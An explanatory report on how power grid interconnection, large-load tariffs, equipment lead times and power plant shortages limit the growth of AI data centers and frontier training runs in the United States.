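# Power Grid Connections and Large-Load Tariffs as a Limit on AI Scaling

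## What does a data center need before it can draw power from the grid?

Companies train AI models in data centers, buildings that hold large numbers of computer chips and the equipment that cools them. The amount of computation used to train a leading language model, called training compute, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard by the research group Epoch AI. Part of that growth comes from better chips and longer training runs. The rest comes from running more chips at once, which requires a larger site and more electricity. In November 2026, the largest site that Epoch AI tracks, the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, could supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing hardware, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*,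 2026).

A data center cannot train models without power, even if it has the chips. Forecasters disagree about whether the electricity system can connect large new data centers fast enough for training compute to keep growing at its past rate. Most frontier training, meaning the training of the most compute-intensive models of their time, takes place in the United States, where most data centers buy their power from the local utility. The disagreement is therefore largely about how American utilities connect very large customers.

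### Power, energy and the yearly peak

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over time. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. A site that draws 1 GW for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour, and a thousand gigawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so a site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a briefing for Congress, cites a Department of Energy estimate that American data centers used 192 TWh in 2024. That was about 4.7 percent of national consumption, or a steady draw of roughly 22 GW.

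Grid planners care more about demand in the busiest hours than about total demand over the year. Supply has to match demand at every moment, so the system must be large enough for the hour of highest demand. Lawson and colleagues explain that the existing American system has enough power plants and lines to take on new demand in most hours. It runs short on the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights.

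In a hypothetical region, customers draw 11 GW on average and 20 GW at the peak, and planners count on 23 GW from power plants. The spare 3 GW gives the region a reserve margin of 15 percent of peak demand. Adding a 1 GW data center that runs around the clock raises average demand to 12 GW, still well below the 23 GW of plant capacity. But it also raises demand on the hottest afternoon to 21 GW, which cuts the reserve margin to 9.5 percent. If planners require 15 percent, the region needs about 1.15 GW more capacity before the data center can safely run through that afternoon.

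Planners count only part of each plant's maximum output, its accredited capacity, because plants can break down and solar farms produce nothing after sunset. Supplying 1.15 GW of accredited capacity would therefore require building more than 1.15 GW of plants. If planners credited gas plants with 80 percent of their maximum and solar farms with 20 percent, it would take about 1.4 GW of gas plants or nearly 6 GW of solar farms.

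### Who decides what

Power plants generate electricity, transmission lines carry it over long distances at more than 100 kilovolts, and distribution lines carry it at lower voltage to homes and most businesses. Substations connect these systems, using transformers to change the voltage and switches to isolate faulty lines. A data center of more than about 20 MW usually connects directly to the transmission system, according to *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, a guide from the clean-energy nonprofit RMI.

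A data center sends its connection request to the local utility, the company that owns the wires in a given territory, usually as a legal monopoly. The utility studies the request and builds most of what the connection needs. Some utilities also own power plants. In much of the country, a grid operator runs the utilities' transmission lines as a regional system and also runs the wholesale power market. The largest, PJM, serves more than 65 million people in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) covers most of Texas. The Southeast and most of the West outside California have no grid operator, so utilities there do the whole job themselves. Grid operators used to have little to do with new customers, but they now review many of the utilities' studies because one large site can affect lines in several territories.

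Two kinds of regulator oversee these companies. A state's utility commission approves customers' rates and contract terms, and often the utility's power plants. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, except in most of Texas, whose grid is largely separate from its neighbors' grids. FERC's June 2026 orders to six grid operators about large customers left retail rates and the siting of power plants to the states. States also keep control over which companies may sell to a large customer, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026).

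A new transmission line can therefore need decisions at both the federal and state levels. FERC-approved rules determine how utilities split the cost. The state commission then decides how much of a utility's share households pay and how much the data center pays.

Both levels work through tariffs, which are published sets of rates and terms that a regulator has approved. A household buys power under a residential tariff. A large-load tariff applies only to very large customers and might, for instance, require them to pay a minimum monthly bill even when their buildings are half empty.

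### One request for 500 MW

Suppose a developer wants 500 MW for a new AI site. Utilities and grid operators call a single new customer with very high demand a large load, but their cutoffs differ. *Comparative Analysis of Large Load Interconnection Requirements Across U.S. Transmission Entities* (Zahedi, Anilkumar and Zamani, 2026) compares eleven of these organizations and finds cutoffs from 10 MW to 75 MW, most often 50 MW. A federal proposal that FERC took up in October 2025 sets the cutoff at 20 MW. The 500 MW site is a large load under all of these definitions.

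The 500 MW request covers the whole site, so the computing hardware gets less than that. Epoch AI assumes that a facility's peak draw is 1.2 to 1.4 times the power its computing hardware uses, which would leave about 360 to 420 MW for the hardware.

The United States has no single procedure for connecting a data center to the grid. Thomas and Matevosyan (2026), in *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads*, a report for an association of grid engineers, identified seven stages from the few complete processes they could find. Many utilities use only some of these stages.

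The developer first talks to the utility, then files an application with a deposit or study fee. The application gives the project's location and size, the date the developer wants power, and a schedule for reaching full demand. Commonwealth Edison, a utility in Illinois, proposed in 2025 to charge $1 million for requests up to 200 MW and $500,000 for each further 100 MW, according to comments that the power company NRG filed with Texas regulators (NRG, 2025). Under that proposal, a 500 MW request would require $2.5 million up front, which is small compared with the billions the site would cost.

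Many utilities also want proof of site control. Thomas and Matevosyan count ownership of the land, a signed lease, or an option to buy or lease enough land for the facility as proof. A 2025 Texas law requires such proof and a study fee of at least $100,000, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. These requirements are meant to turn away developers who have no real project yet.

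A quick screening gives a rough cost and date. The system impact study that follows determines what the utility must build and who is responsible for it. Engineers add the new site to a computer model of the grid and check for problems at the summer peak, at the winter peak and in spring hours when demand is low. They also simulate the failure of a line or a power plant, because the grid has to keep working through such failures.

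Suppose two lines feed an area that draws 600 MW at its peak, and each line can carry 900 MW. If one line fails, the other can carry the whole load. Adding a 500 MW data center would fail the test, because the surviving line would have to carry 1,100 MW, 200 MW more than it can. The area needs a third line or heavier wires, and until the utility builds them, it can promise the data center only 300 MW.

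Such a promise is called firm service, and it requires the supplier to provide the power at all hours, including the yearly peak. The utility might offer the remaining 200 MW as non-firm service, which it may cut back when the grid is strained. The customer usually accepts this in return for an earlier connection. The site would have to give up those 200 MW if a line failed on the hottest afternoon, but on most days it would run at full power.

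Engineers first look for overloaded lines, but a data center can also disrupt the grid through sudden changes in its demand. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia led data centers at 60 facilities to switch to backup power almost simultaneously, and the grid lost more than 1,500 MW of demand. Thomas and Matevosyan also describe AI sites whose demand swings up and down many times a minute or even many times a second, which could damage generators elsewhere on the grid. So utilities now also simulate how the site's own equipment behaves in a disturbance. These simulations need detailed data from the developer, who often supplies it late.

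A finished study can also go out of date. In Texas, a site must be included in its neighbors' studies once its own studies are complete and its developer has signed the agreements and posted the money, according to ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025). If a 300 MW neighbor in the two-line example met those conditions first, the developer's 300 MW of firm service would no longer be available and the engineers would have to redo the study. ERCOT considers such restudies unavoidable in many cases because many requests in its region are for 1 GW or more.

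The facilities study turns the list of fixes into engineering designs, a cost estimate and a schedule. According to National Grid's guide for developers, *New York Large Load Transmission Interconnections*, the estimate does not bind the utility, and the final cost may be 30 percent higher or 15 percent lower.

After the interconnection study, the developer has to commit by signing an interconnection agreement, which settles the technical requirements, who builds what and who pays. The developer usually also has to post financial security so that the utility does not lose its money if the project is canceled. A service agreement under the utility's tariff sets the price of the electricity. In Texas, a developer risks losing the project's place in the queue unless it signs, pays and tells the utility to start building within 180 days of the study's approval.

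Construction usually starts only at this point, and it can take years. The developer typically pays the full cost of equipment that serves only the site, such as a short line, transformers and a new substation. Other work, known as network upgrades, strengthens the wider grid, like the heavier wires in the example, and can be far from the site. RMI notes that utilities typically spread the cost of these upgrades over all customers, on the reasoning that everyone benefits, though some make the new customer pay.

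Energization is the date a site may start drawing power from the grid. In Texas, ERCOT must first have the site in its control room's model, working measurements from the site's meters, and an assessment of how the site will behave when the voltage dips.

The site may still have to wait for full power, because its demand rises on an agreed schedule. In the example, it could run at 300 MW while the utility replaces the wires. ERCOT must approve each increase in writing once the upgrade it depends on is working. Some utilities and grid operators also limit how fast demand may change. Zahedi and colleagues found limits between 10 and 30 MW per minute. At 20 MW per minute, the 500 MW site would need 25 minutes to go from idle to full power. An AI company would have to start and stop its training runs slowly enough to stay within the limit.

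### Two queues

A utility or grid operator's load queue is the list of requests for power that it has not yet dealt with. Power plants and batteries that want to connect wait in a separate generator queue. Engineers study whether the grid can carry a power plant's output away, while for a data center they study whether it can deliver enough power to one spot. FERC has had standard procedures for generators since 2003, and in 2023 it told grid operators to study plants in groups and to favor those that are ready to build. Large loads have no comparable national rulebook. Texas adopted group studies for some of them in June 2026, when its utility commission approved a process for studying certain requests of 75 MW or more in batches, according to Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms*.

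Press accounts often confuse the wait to connect a data center with the wait to connect a power plant. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), an article in the magazine Works in Progress, gives a wait of 55 months for 2023. This is the median for power plants, but a reader could easily take it for the wait of a data center. The article also reports that developers withdrew 72 percent of the requests they had made since 2000, but doesn't make clear which queue the figure describes. Neither number is good evidence of how long a data center waits or how likely it is to give up.

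The load and generator queues affect each other. RMI points out that the process for connecting large loads does not include a check on whether the region has enough power plants, which is left to markets or separate planning. Utilities that own their plants are less able to separate the two, because they must find generation for every customer they take on. Either way, a site can pass every study of its grid connection and still depend on plants that are waiting in the generator queue.

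### Buying, sharing or building a power plant

A deal with a power plant does not necessarily secure a grid connection for a data center. Under an ordinary power purchase agreement, the plant delivers electricity to the grid and the data center takes electricity from the grid in a separate transaction, so the buyer still has to go through the load queue.

A co-located data center sits at a power plant and gets electricity directly from it. FERC (2026), in an order about PJM, uses the term for customers who connect on the plant's side of the point where the plant joins the transmission system. For example, a 500 MW data center beside a 1 GW nuclear plant could take half the plant's output before it reached the public grid.

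Behind-the-meter generation means power plants on the customer's side of the meter. xAI's data center in Memphis could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines on the site while it waited for transmission upgrades, according to Works in Progress. At least three of the seven sites in OpenAI's Stargate program will also use their own gas plants, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

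Building a data center with its own power plant does not always avoid the wait for a grid connection. According to ERCOT, when a new data center and a new power plant in Texas share one connection, the data center still goes through the load process and the plant through the generator process.

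## How much power do frontier training runs and their sites use?

A 500 MW AI site like the one in the example above would be large, but well below the size of the largest. The 99 AI data centers in Epoch AI's database average about 160 MW of computing hardware each, and the largest has more than 1,200 MW. Companies want sites that big partly because training runs keep growing, so estimates of frontier AI's power needs often start from a single run.

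### The power behind one run

As of August 2025, the training runs for Grok 3 and Grok 4, two models from Elon Musk's xAI, used the most power of any with enough public data for an estimate. xAI trained them on at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Colossus, its first data center in Memphis, which had a peak capacity of about 150 MW. The estimate comes from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research with power companies.

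The chips account for less than half of the 150 MW. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. A server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, because it also contains ordinary processors, cooling and network equipment. Larger clusters need still more equipment, which brings the total to around 1,500 watts per chip, or 150 MW for 100,000 chips. OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out two years before Grok 3, needed a cluster of about 22 MW.

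EPRI reports a training run's facility power, which is the data center's total peak draw, including cooling. Epoch AI ranks sites by IT power, which covers only the computing hardware, so comparing the two figures requires converting one first.

### From compute growth to power growth

The EPRI forecast rests on a simple relation. A run's training compute equals the power the run draws, times the number of calculations the hardware performs per unit of energy, times the length of the run. Dividing by the last two gives the power, and the yearly growth rates follow the same pattern:

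power growth = compute growth ÷ (efficiency growth × run-length growth)

Each term is a yearly multiplier, so a 40 percent improvement is written as 1.4. Suppose a run draws 100 MW this year, and next year's run needs four times the compute, uses hardware that is 40 percent more efficient, and lasts 26 percent longer. Next year's run will draw 100 × 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or about 227 MW. These are roughly the historical rates, and the result is close to EPRI's finding that the power draw of frontier runs has grown by a factor of 2.2 a year since 2018.

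For the years to 2030, EPRI puts a range on each term:

- **Compute** grows 4.2 times a year, the rate since 2018, with an uncertainty range of 3.6 to 4.9.
- **Efficiency** improves by 33 to 52 percent a year. The low figure is the average of two historical estimates, 26 percent for a broad set of chips and 40 percent for nine widely used AI chips. The high figure adds a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers in training, which could double efficiency over five years because the hardware can process shorter numbers faster.
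- **Run length** grows by 10 to 20 percent a year, well below the historical 26 to 50 percent.

EPRI expects run length to grow more slowly because many runs already last about 100 days and competitors release new models every few months. Growth of 15 percent a year would still give 200-day runs by 2030. Earlier research cited by EPRI found that a run should never last longer than 14 or 15 months, because a rival who started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake it. If runs cannot get much longer, companies need more chips working at once to reach the same compute, which is the main reason EPRI's forecast is steeper than the historical trend.

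The middle values of the three ranges give power growth of 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.6 times a year. EPRI's model drew random values for the three terms many times and computed the power growth for each draw. The median was 2.6, and 80 percent of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. Setting every term to the fast-growth end of its range would give about 3.3, but such combinations are rare.

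The forecast also needs a starting level. EPRI fitted a trend line to the five largest models at each point in time and raised it somewhat to represent the very largest runs. The line reaches about 80 MW at the start of 2025. Five years of growth at 2.2 times a year multiplies that by 52, to about 4 GW, and growth at 2.9 times a year multiplies it by 205, to about 16 GW. EPRI gives this range for the largest run in 2030, and 1 to 2 GW for 2028. For comparison, the largest American power plant has a capacity of around 7 GW (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*).

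Small changes in the inputs change the five-year projection a lot. Starting from Grok 3's 150 MW would nearly double both ends of the range, but would probably overstate the trend, because the largest run at any given time tends to be above it. The growth rate of compute is a more serious uncertainty. Epoch AI's newer estimate is that compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. With that rate and the middle values for the other terms, the same formula gives power growth of about 3.1 times a year, which is above EPRI's range.

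### What the forecast leaves out

EPRI's forecast of 4 to 16 GW is an estimate of how much power the largest training runs would need if compute kept growing at its past rate. EPRI did not model whether anyone can supply that power, so the forecast is not evidence that such runs will happen. EPRI says it is unclear whether a 10 GW run will be feasible by 2030, even for a company that spreads it over several sites.

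The three terms also affect each other. If runs stop getting longer, companies may accept slower growth in compute instead of building larger clusters. EPRI therefore keeps the historical growth rate of 2.2 times a year as a more cautious alternative, which still leads to more than 4 GW in 2030. More efficient chips may not reduce power demand, because a company short of power would probably use them to train a larger model with the same electricity. The formula does not capture this because it takes compute growth as given.

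EPRI held other factors constant because it found no clear trend in them. One is the share of their chips' theoretical speed that training runs achieve, typically 30 to 40 percent. Raising that to 60 percent would cut the number of chips a run needs by a third or more, though each chip would draw a little more power.

Public data since the forecast cannot confirm or refute it. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, a chart that draws on Epoch AI's database of models, still put the largest run at a little over 100 MW in August 2026, while EPRI's growth rates would imply roughly 280 to 440 MW by then. But the chart can only include a run if its developer discloses enough to estimate its power, and Epoch AI has limited data on the compute of closed models released after early 2025. The lack of larger runs in the chart more likely reflects secrecy than a halt in growth. The size of the sites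 is better evidence, because satellites can photograph them.

### The largest campuses in late 2026

Which site is largest depends on the measure and the month. Epoch AI's November 6 chart still showed New Carlisle first in current IT power, followed by Colossus 2, the second Memphis site of xAI (now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI), with about 946 MW. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which puts it first. The table shows the three leading sites by current IT power and two campuses that should overtake most of them by 2028.

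| Campus | Current IT power | Planned IT power | Planned completion | Power source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW | Early 2027 | Own gas turbines in Mississippi |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | Early 2028 | Utility grid |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | No later phase listed | Late 2026 | Texas grid and on-site gas turbines |
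| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | Below 636 MW | 2,263 MW | Spring 2028 | Utility grid |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | None yet | 1,632 MW | 2028 | Three new gas plants |

Fairwater Wisconsin is the largest site by planned IT power. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico to reach 1,750 MW in 2028, which would also make it larger than any site operating today.

The sites differ more in their power sources than in their size. Amazon chose New Carlisle for its access to transmission lines, and the local utility, Indiana Michigan Power, worked with Amazon to provide the high-voltage equipment, according to DataCenterNews. SpaceXAI put its turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Abilene uses both the grid and on-site turbines. Grid Status' *Hype or Hyperscale* counted what appear to be ten gas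 turbines there. At 36.8 MW each, they could supply 368 MW, less than half of what the computing hardware can draw. The developer, Crusoe, describes them as backup.

The ranking changes again for computing capacity, which Epoch AI measures in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed. Colossus 2 still leads, with about 1,475,000. Abilene has 1,019,000 and New Carlisle 818,000, although New Carlisle has over 200 MW more IT power. New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2 chip, which needs more power than Nvidia's recent chips for the same amount of computation.

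### From IT power to a grid connection

A utility has to plan for the power of the whole facility. To estimate it, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for sites of large cloud companies such as Amazon and Google and by 1.4 for most others, unless there is better evidence about a particular site. This gives about 1,240 MW for New Carlisle's 1,037 MW of IT power and about 2,310 MW for its planned 1,925 MW, which is close to the 2.2 GW that DataCenterNews reports for the finished campus. Abilene's 824 MW, multiplied by 1.4, gives about 1,150 MW, and EPRI lists the campus at 1.2 GW.

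By the same conversion, Fairwater Wisconsin would need about 2.7 GW. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that Microsoft's Fairwater relies on the grid for all its power. If that is true of the Wisconsin site, it would need a connection more than five times as large as the 500 MW request in the earlier example. Colossus 2 would need about 1.7 GW by the same method, but its connection can be much smaller because its own turbines supply power.

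Epoch AI's multipliers apply to the hours of highest demand. Annual averages are lower. Google's data centers, for example, used only about 9 percent more energy in 2025 than their computing equipment did. Cooling systems use the most power on hot days, so the peak figure matters for a firm connection, not the average.

Data centers draw an average of 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, according to Epoch AI, because some hardware is idle or down for maintenance. At that rate, New Carlisle's 1,240 MW facility would draw about 750 to 1,000 MW on average. Forecasts that assume every site runs at full capacity all year would overstate AI's energy use.

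### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

Operators rarely publish the IT power of their sites. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates this power from satellite images, permits and company statements, using two main methods.

The more reliable way is to count chips. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the power each one's server draws, then adds 14 percent for network switches and other computing equipment outside the servers. For Colossus 2, it instead used a securities filing that listed the first two clusters at 210 MW and 220 MW, which it took to mean server power. Adding 14 percent to the first gives 239 MW of IT power for October 2025, and adding it to both gives 490 MW for April 2026. By June the site had at least about 830 MW of server power, and adding the same 14 percent gives the 946 MW in the November chart.

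Where chip numbers are missing, Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so its cooling capacity indicates how much power it can use. Researchers count the cooling units in satellite images and estimate each unit's capacity from its type, size and fans. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and their model gave a total capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow listed in a permit implied almost exactly the same number.

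Estimating power from cooling equipment can go badly wrong when researchers misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the units at Fairwater Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which it recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers, which remove heat less effectively. New Carlisle is even harder to estimate because, like many Amazon data centers, it has no visible cooling equipment outside, so Epoch AI relies on regulatory filings, chip efficiency and third-party reports.

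Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, the true figure is probably between about 740 and 1,450 MW. Colossus 2's 1,246 MW is well within this range, so it is uncertain which site ranks higher, even though the SpaceXAI figures are probably more reliable. The planned figures are also uncertain because construction schedules change. For example, Microsoft paused work on the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025.

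The database is also incomplete. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Its researchers looked for the largest sites first, so the gaps probably affect the record for the largest site less than they affect any total.

### Why computing capacity grows faster than power

The record for IT power at a single site has grown about 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The record for computing capacity at a single site has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months, as Epoch AI found in June 2026. The first Colossus had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and Colossus 2 now has 1,475,000, which also works out to a doubling every seven months.

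Computing capacity at the record sites has grown faster than power use because chips have become more efficient. Capacity has grown 3.3 times a year and power 2.3 times, so each megawatt supports about 40 percent more computing capacity every year. Leading AI chips have improved their energy efficiency at about the same rate. The close match is partly luck, because the fit for computing capacity uses only ten record-holders. When Epoch AI randomly varied the data within their likely errors, the growth in computing capacity ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year.

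Among the table's leading sites, the chips at New Carlisle provide about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, while those at Abilene provide about 1,240. A company can therefore set a record for computing capacity with a site that uses less power than its rival's.

The power of the largest site has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year, near the bottom of EPRI's range for training runs. Companies have so far built sites fast enough for the slower version of EPRI's forecast. Epoch AI expects no site to have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so site power would have to grow faster after that to return to the trend.

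### A run, a site, a company's fleet and all AI computing

A site's capacity is only a rough guide to the size of the runs it hosts. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, so a single training run may not get all 1,246 MW. EPRI notes that the New Carlisle campus could reportedly support one enormous run, but that Amazon may use it for smaller models or for inference (running finished models for users). A run can also exceed one site's capacity if a company links several campuses, though few have done so at large scale.

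A company's fleet is all the computing it owns or rents, at every site. OpenAI disclosed that its fleet's data center capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI also estimated in an internal memo that its competitor Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, a May 2026 Epoch AI article, reports these figures and cites outside forecasts that each company will have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026.

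Developers use most of their computing fleets for work other than the final training run of their next model. Ostrovsky shows that at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, final runs took less than a quarter of spending on computing for research and development. The rest went to experiments and to models that the companies never released. Inference also uses part of the fleet. A developer short of power at its largest site can therefore draw on other computing, but much of it is in different places and is hard to combine in one run.

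The world's AI data centers had a capacity of roughly 30 GW, including cooling, at the end of 2025. The five best-equipped frontier developers probably used less than half of the computing in them. By then, chipmakers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million, or 10 to 15 percent of those running. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent. Google's and Meta's frontier labs probably add about 15 percent.

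Epoch AI calls these shares more tentative than its usual data, particularly for Google and Meta, which also use their chips to serve cloud customers and recommend content. The rest of the world's AI computing probably goes to smaller developers, open models, and systems in fields such as biology and robotics.

The low share lets the leading developers grow somewhat without waiting for new grid connections, by renting computing that already has power. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it agreed to rent all of the first Colossus site. In Epoch AI's illustration of how long such growth could continue, the two largest developers start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five.

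## Why does a grid connection take longer than building the data center?

Construction crews can build a gigawatt campus in about two years. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years across sites, though some of those dates were projections. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (updated November 2026) reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

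Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show that land clearing or construction has begun, so its figure leaves out any time the developer spent beforehand finding a site and arranging power. Developers of the largest campuses also look for places where power is available soon, as Amazon did at New Carlisle. Two years is therefore a fair estimate of how long construction takes, but it doesn't reliably indicate how long an ordinary request for power takes.

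Connection times vary much more than construction times. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives lead times from planning to connection of 10 years in Amsterdam and Tokyo, 7 years in London, Frankfurt and Virginia, 5 years in Atlanta, 2.5 years in Dallas and 2 years in Mumbai. These are single figures for whole regions, and they include planning work that Epoch AI's figures leave out. The planning work could explain a difference of a year or so, but not the gap in Virginia, which has by far the most data center capacity of these places. In Dallas, there may be hardly any gap.

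Some countries have paused new applications or changed their connection rules. When Song and colleagues wrote, grid operators in the Netherlands, Denmark and Canada had paused new applications. Since January 2026, Dutch rules have given priority to uses such as housing, hospitals, schools and defense, so a data center that is ready to build may still have to wait behind them. Since December 2025, Ireland has required data centers of 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 MW) or more to provide generation on or near the site. The United Kingdom replaced its first-come, first-served system with one that favors projects ready to build.

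### Plans made for slower growth

A utility can connect a large site fairly quickly if its lines and power plants have spare capacity. Otherwise the site has to wait until the utility's long-term plans account for it. Many states require a utility to file a resource plan every two or three years, listing the power plants it expects to build, buy or close. Transmission plans follow separate schedules. PJM updates its regional plan every year, and a 2024 FERC rule requires regions to produce a 20-year plan at least once every five years.

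Suppose a developer asks for 1 GW just after the local utility has filed its resource plan. The next plan may be two years away, and the state commission then needs time to review it. The utility can propose a new plant sooner, but it usually needs the commission's approval before committing the money.

This schedule suited a grid where demand barely changed. In Osmonbekov (2026), *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, the consultant Rob Gramlich of Grid Strategies says the industry "got out of practice" at building after about 25 years of little growth. Utilities had spare capacity from the expansions of the 1980s and 1990s and saw little reason to add more.

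Forecasts have since risen sharply. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid in the United States and Canada, forecasts each year how much summer peak demand will grow over the next ten years. Its forecast rose from 55 GW in 2022 to 80 GW in 2023, 132 GW in 2024 and 224 GW in 2025. A utility that planned around the 2022 forecast prepared for about a quarter of the growth NERC now expects. The latest forecast could also be too high, since many requests for power never become data centers. If a utility builds too much, its other customers may have to pay for the excess.

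### Why the studies take longer

Engineers study each request assuming that earlier projects will go ahead. When one of those projects drops out, they may have to redo the studies for the requests behind it. In the two-line example, they would have to study the area yet again if the 300 MW neighbor canceled.

Most of the evidence on restudies is about power plants. *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System* (Heidari, 2026) cites a 2021 filing in which MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, told FERC that restudies often cascade from one project to the next and significantly delay agreements. Projects that withdrew from PJM's first transitional study group had spent an average of 536 days in it (PJM, 2026). Works in Progress describes an extreme case in which a restudy raised a 242 MW wind project's upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the project was running.

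Heidari argues that withdrawals spread through the queue much as failures spread between banks. When a project leaves, its share of the upgrade costs passes to its neighbors, and some of them leave too. Data for seven grid operators include 39 monthly bursts of withdrawals, the largest about 67 times the regional average.

But the bursts can have simpler causes. In May 2026, PJM closed its old queue and removed 353 projects totaling 43.1 GW at once, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). In the same wave, 126 projects left the queue of SPP, a grid operator in the central United States, after their study results came out. Heidari found that belonging to the same study group had only a small effect, 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points in the four regions where it was statistically significant. Restudies clearly cause delay, but the evidence that one withdrawal triggers the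 next is weak.

The studies have also become harder because engineers now have to simulate how data centers react to disturbances as well as what happens when lines and power plants fail. In July 2024, data centers in northern Virginia switched to backup power at the same time, cutting demand on the grid by more than 1,500 MW. Power plants were then producing more than the grid needed, which pushes up voltage and frequency until operators correct it.

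The backup systems worked as intended, protecting computers from a disturbance on the grid, but it was dangerous for so many of them to react at once.

Some operators now require large sites to stay connected through brief voltage dips, which is known as fault ride-through. In Song and colleagues' comparison, ERCOT and the Danish, Dutch and French operators had such a requirement, but PJM, whose territory includes northern Virginia, did not. NERC issued an alert about large loads in September 2025 and raised it to Level 3, its highest, in May 2026. Heidari notes that this was the third Level 3 alert in NERC's history.

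### Lines, transformers and breakers

If a study finds that a site needs a new transmission line, building it will probably take up most of the wait. New transmission takes four to eight years in advanced economies (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers*), so the site would wait five to nine years if the studies and agreements take a year. Song and colleagues give a similar range of five to ten years for grid work, compared with 18 to 36 months for building a data center. A line needs land, permits and an environmental review along its whole route, not just for one site as a data center does.

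A delay to one transmission line can limit the power supply of a whole region. PJM's planned 500-kilovolt line between Chanceford and Doubs is behind schedule. Langbein (2025) reported in *27/28 BRA Results* that the delay cut the power planners can count on importing into the Baltimore and Washington area by 621 MW.

A site next to a strong line still needs a substation with transformers and breakers, the switches that disconnect faulty equipment. Average lead times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to International Energy Agency data that Song and colleagues cite. Construction usually starts only after the developer signs an agreement, so much of this lead time adds to the study time.

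Utilities sometimes promise a connection date before they learn that they cannot get the equipment in time. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a utility that offers 500 MW for 2027 and later postpones it to 2029 because it cannot get transformers and breakers sooner. The article presents this as a common experience but does not name a utility. It also reports that utilities often pay no penalty for the delay, even when the developer has committed billions of dollars.

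### The wait for new power plants

New lines do not help if the region has too few power plants to meet peak demand. PJM expects that a gigawatt of new demand can appear within 12 to 18 months, but a gas plant takes far longer to develop. According to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026), lead times have grown from about 18 months to between three and four years for both gas turbines and step-up transformers, which raise a plant's output to the voltage of the transmission lines. Developing a gas plant now takes 44 months, up from 24.

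The EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, reported that developers planned to add only 6.3 GW of gas capacity nationwide in 2026. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect additions of less than 10 GW a year in 2026 and 2027, and more from 2028. They see many more turbines for sale on the secondary market, so the wait for turbines may already be getting shorter.

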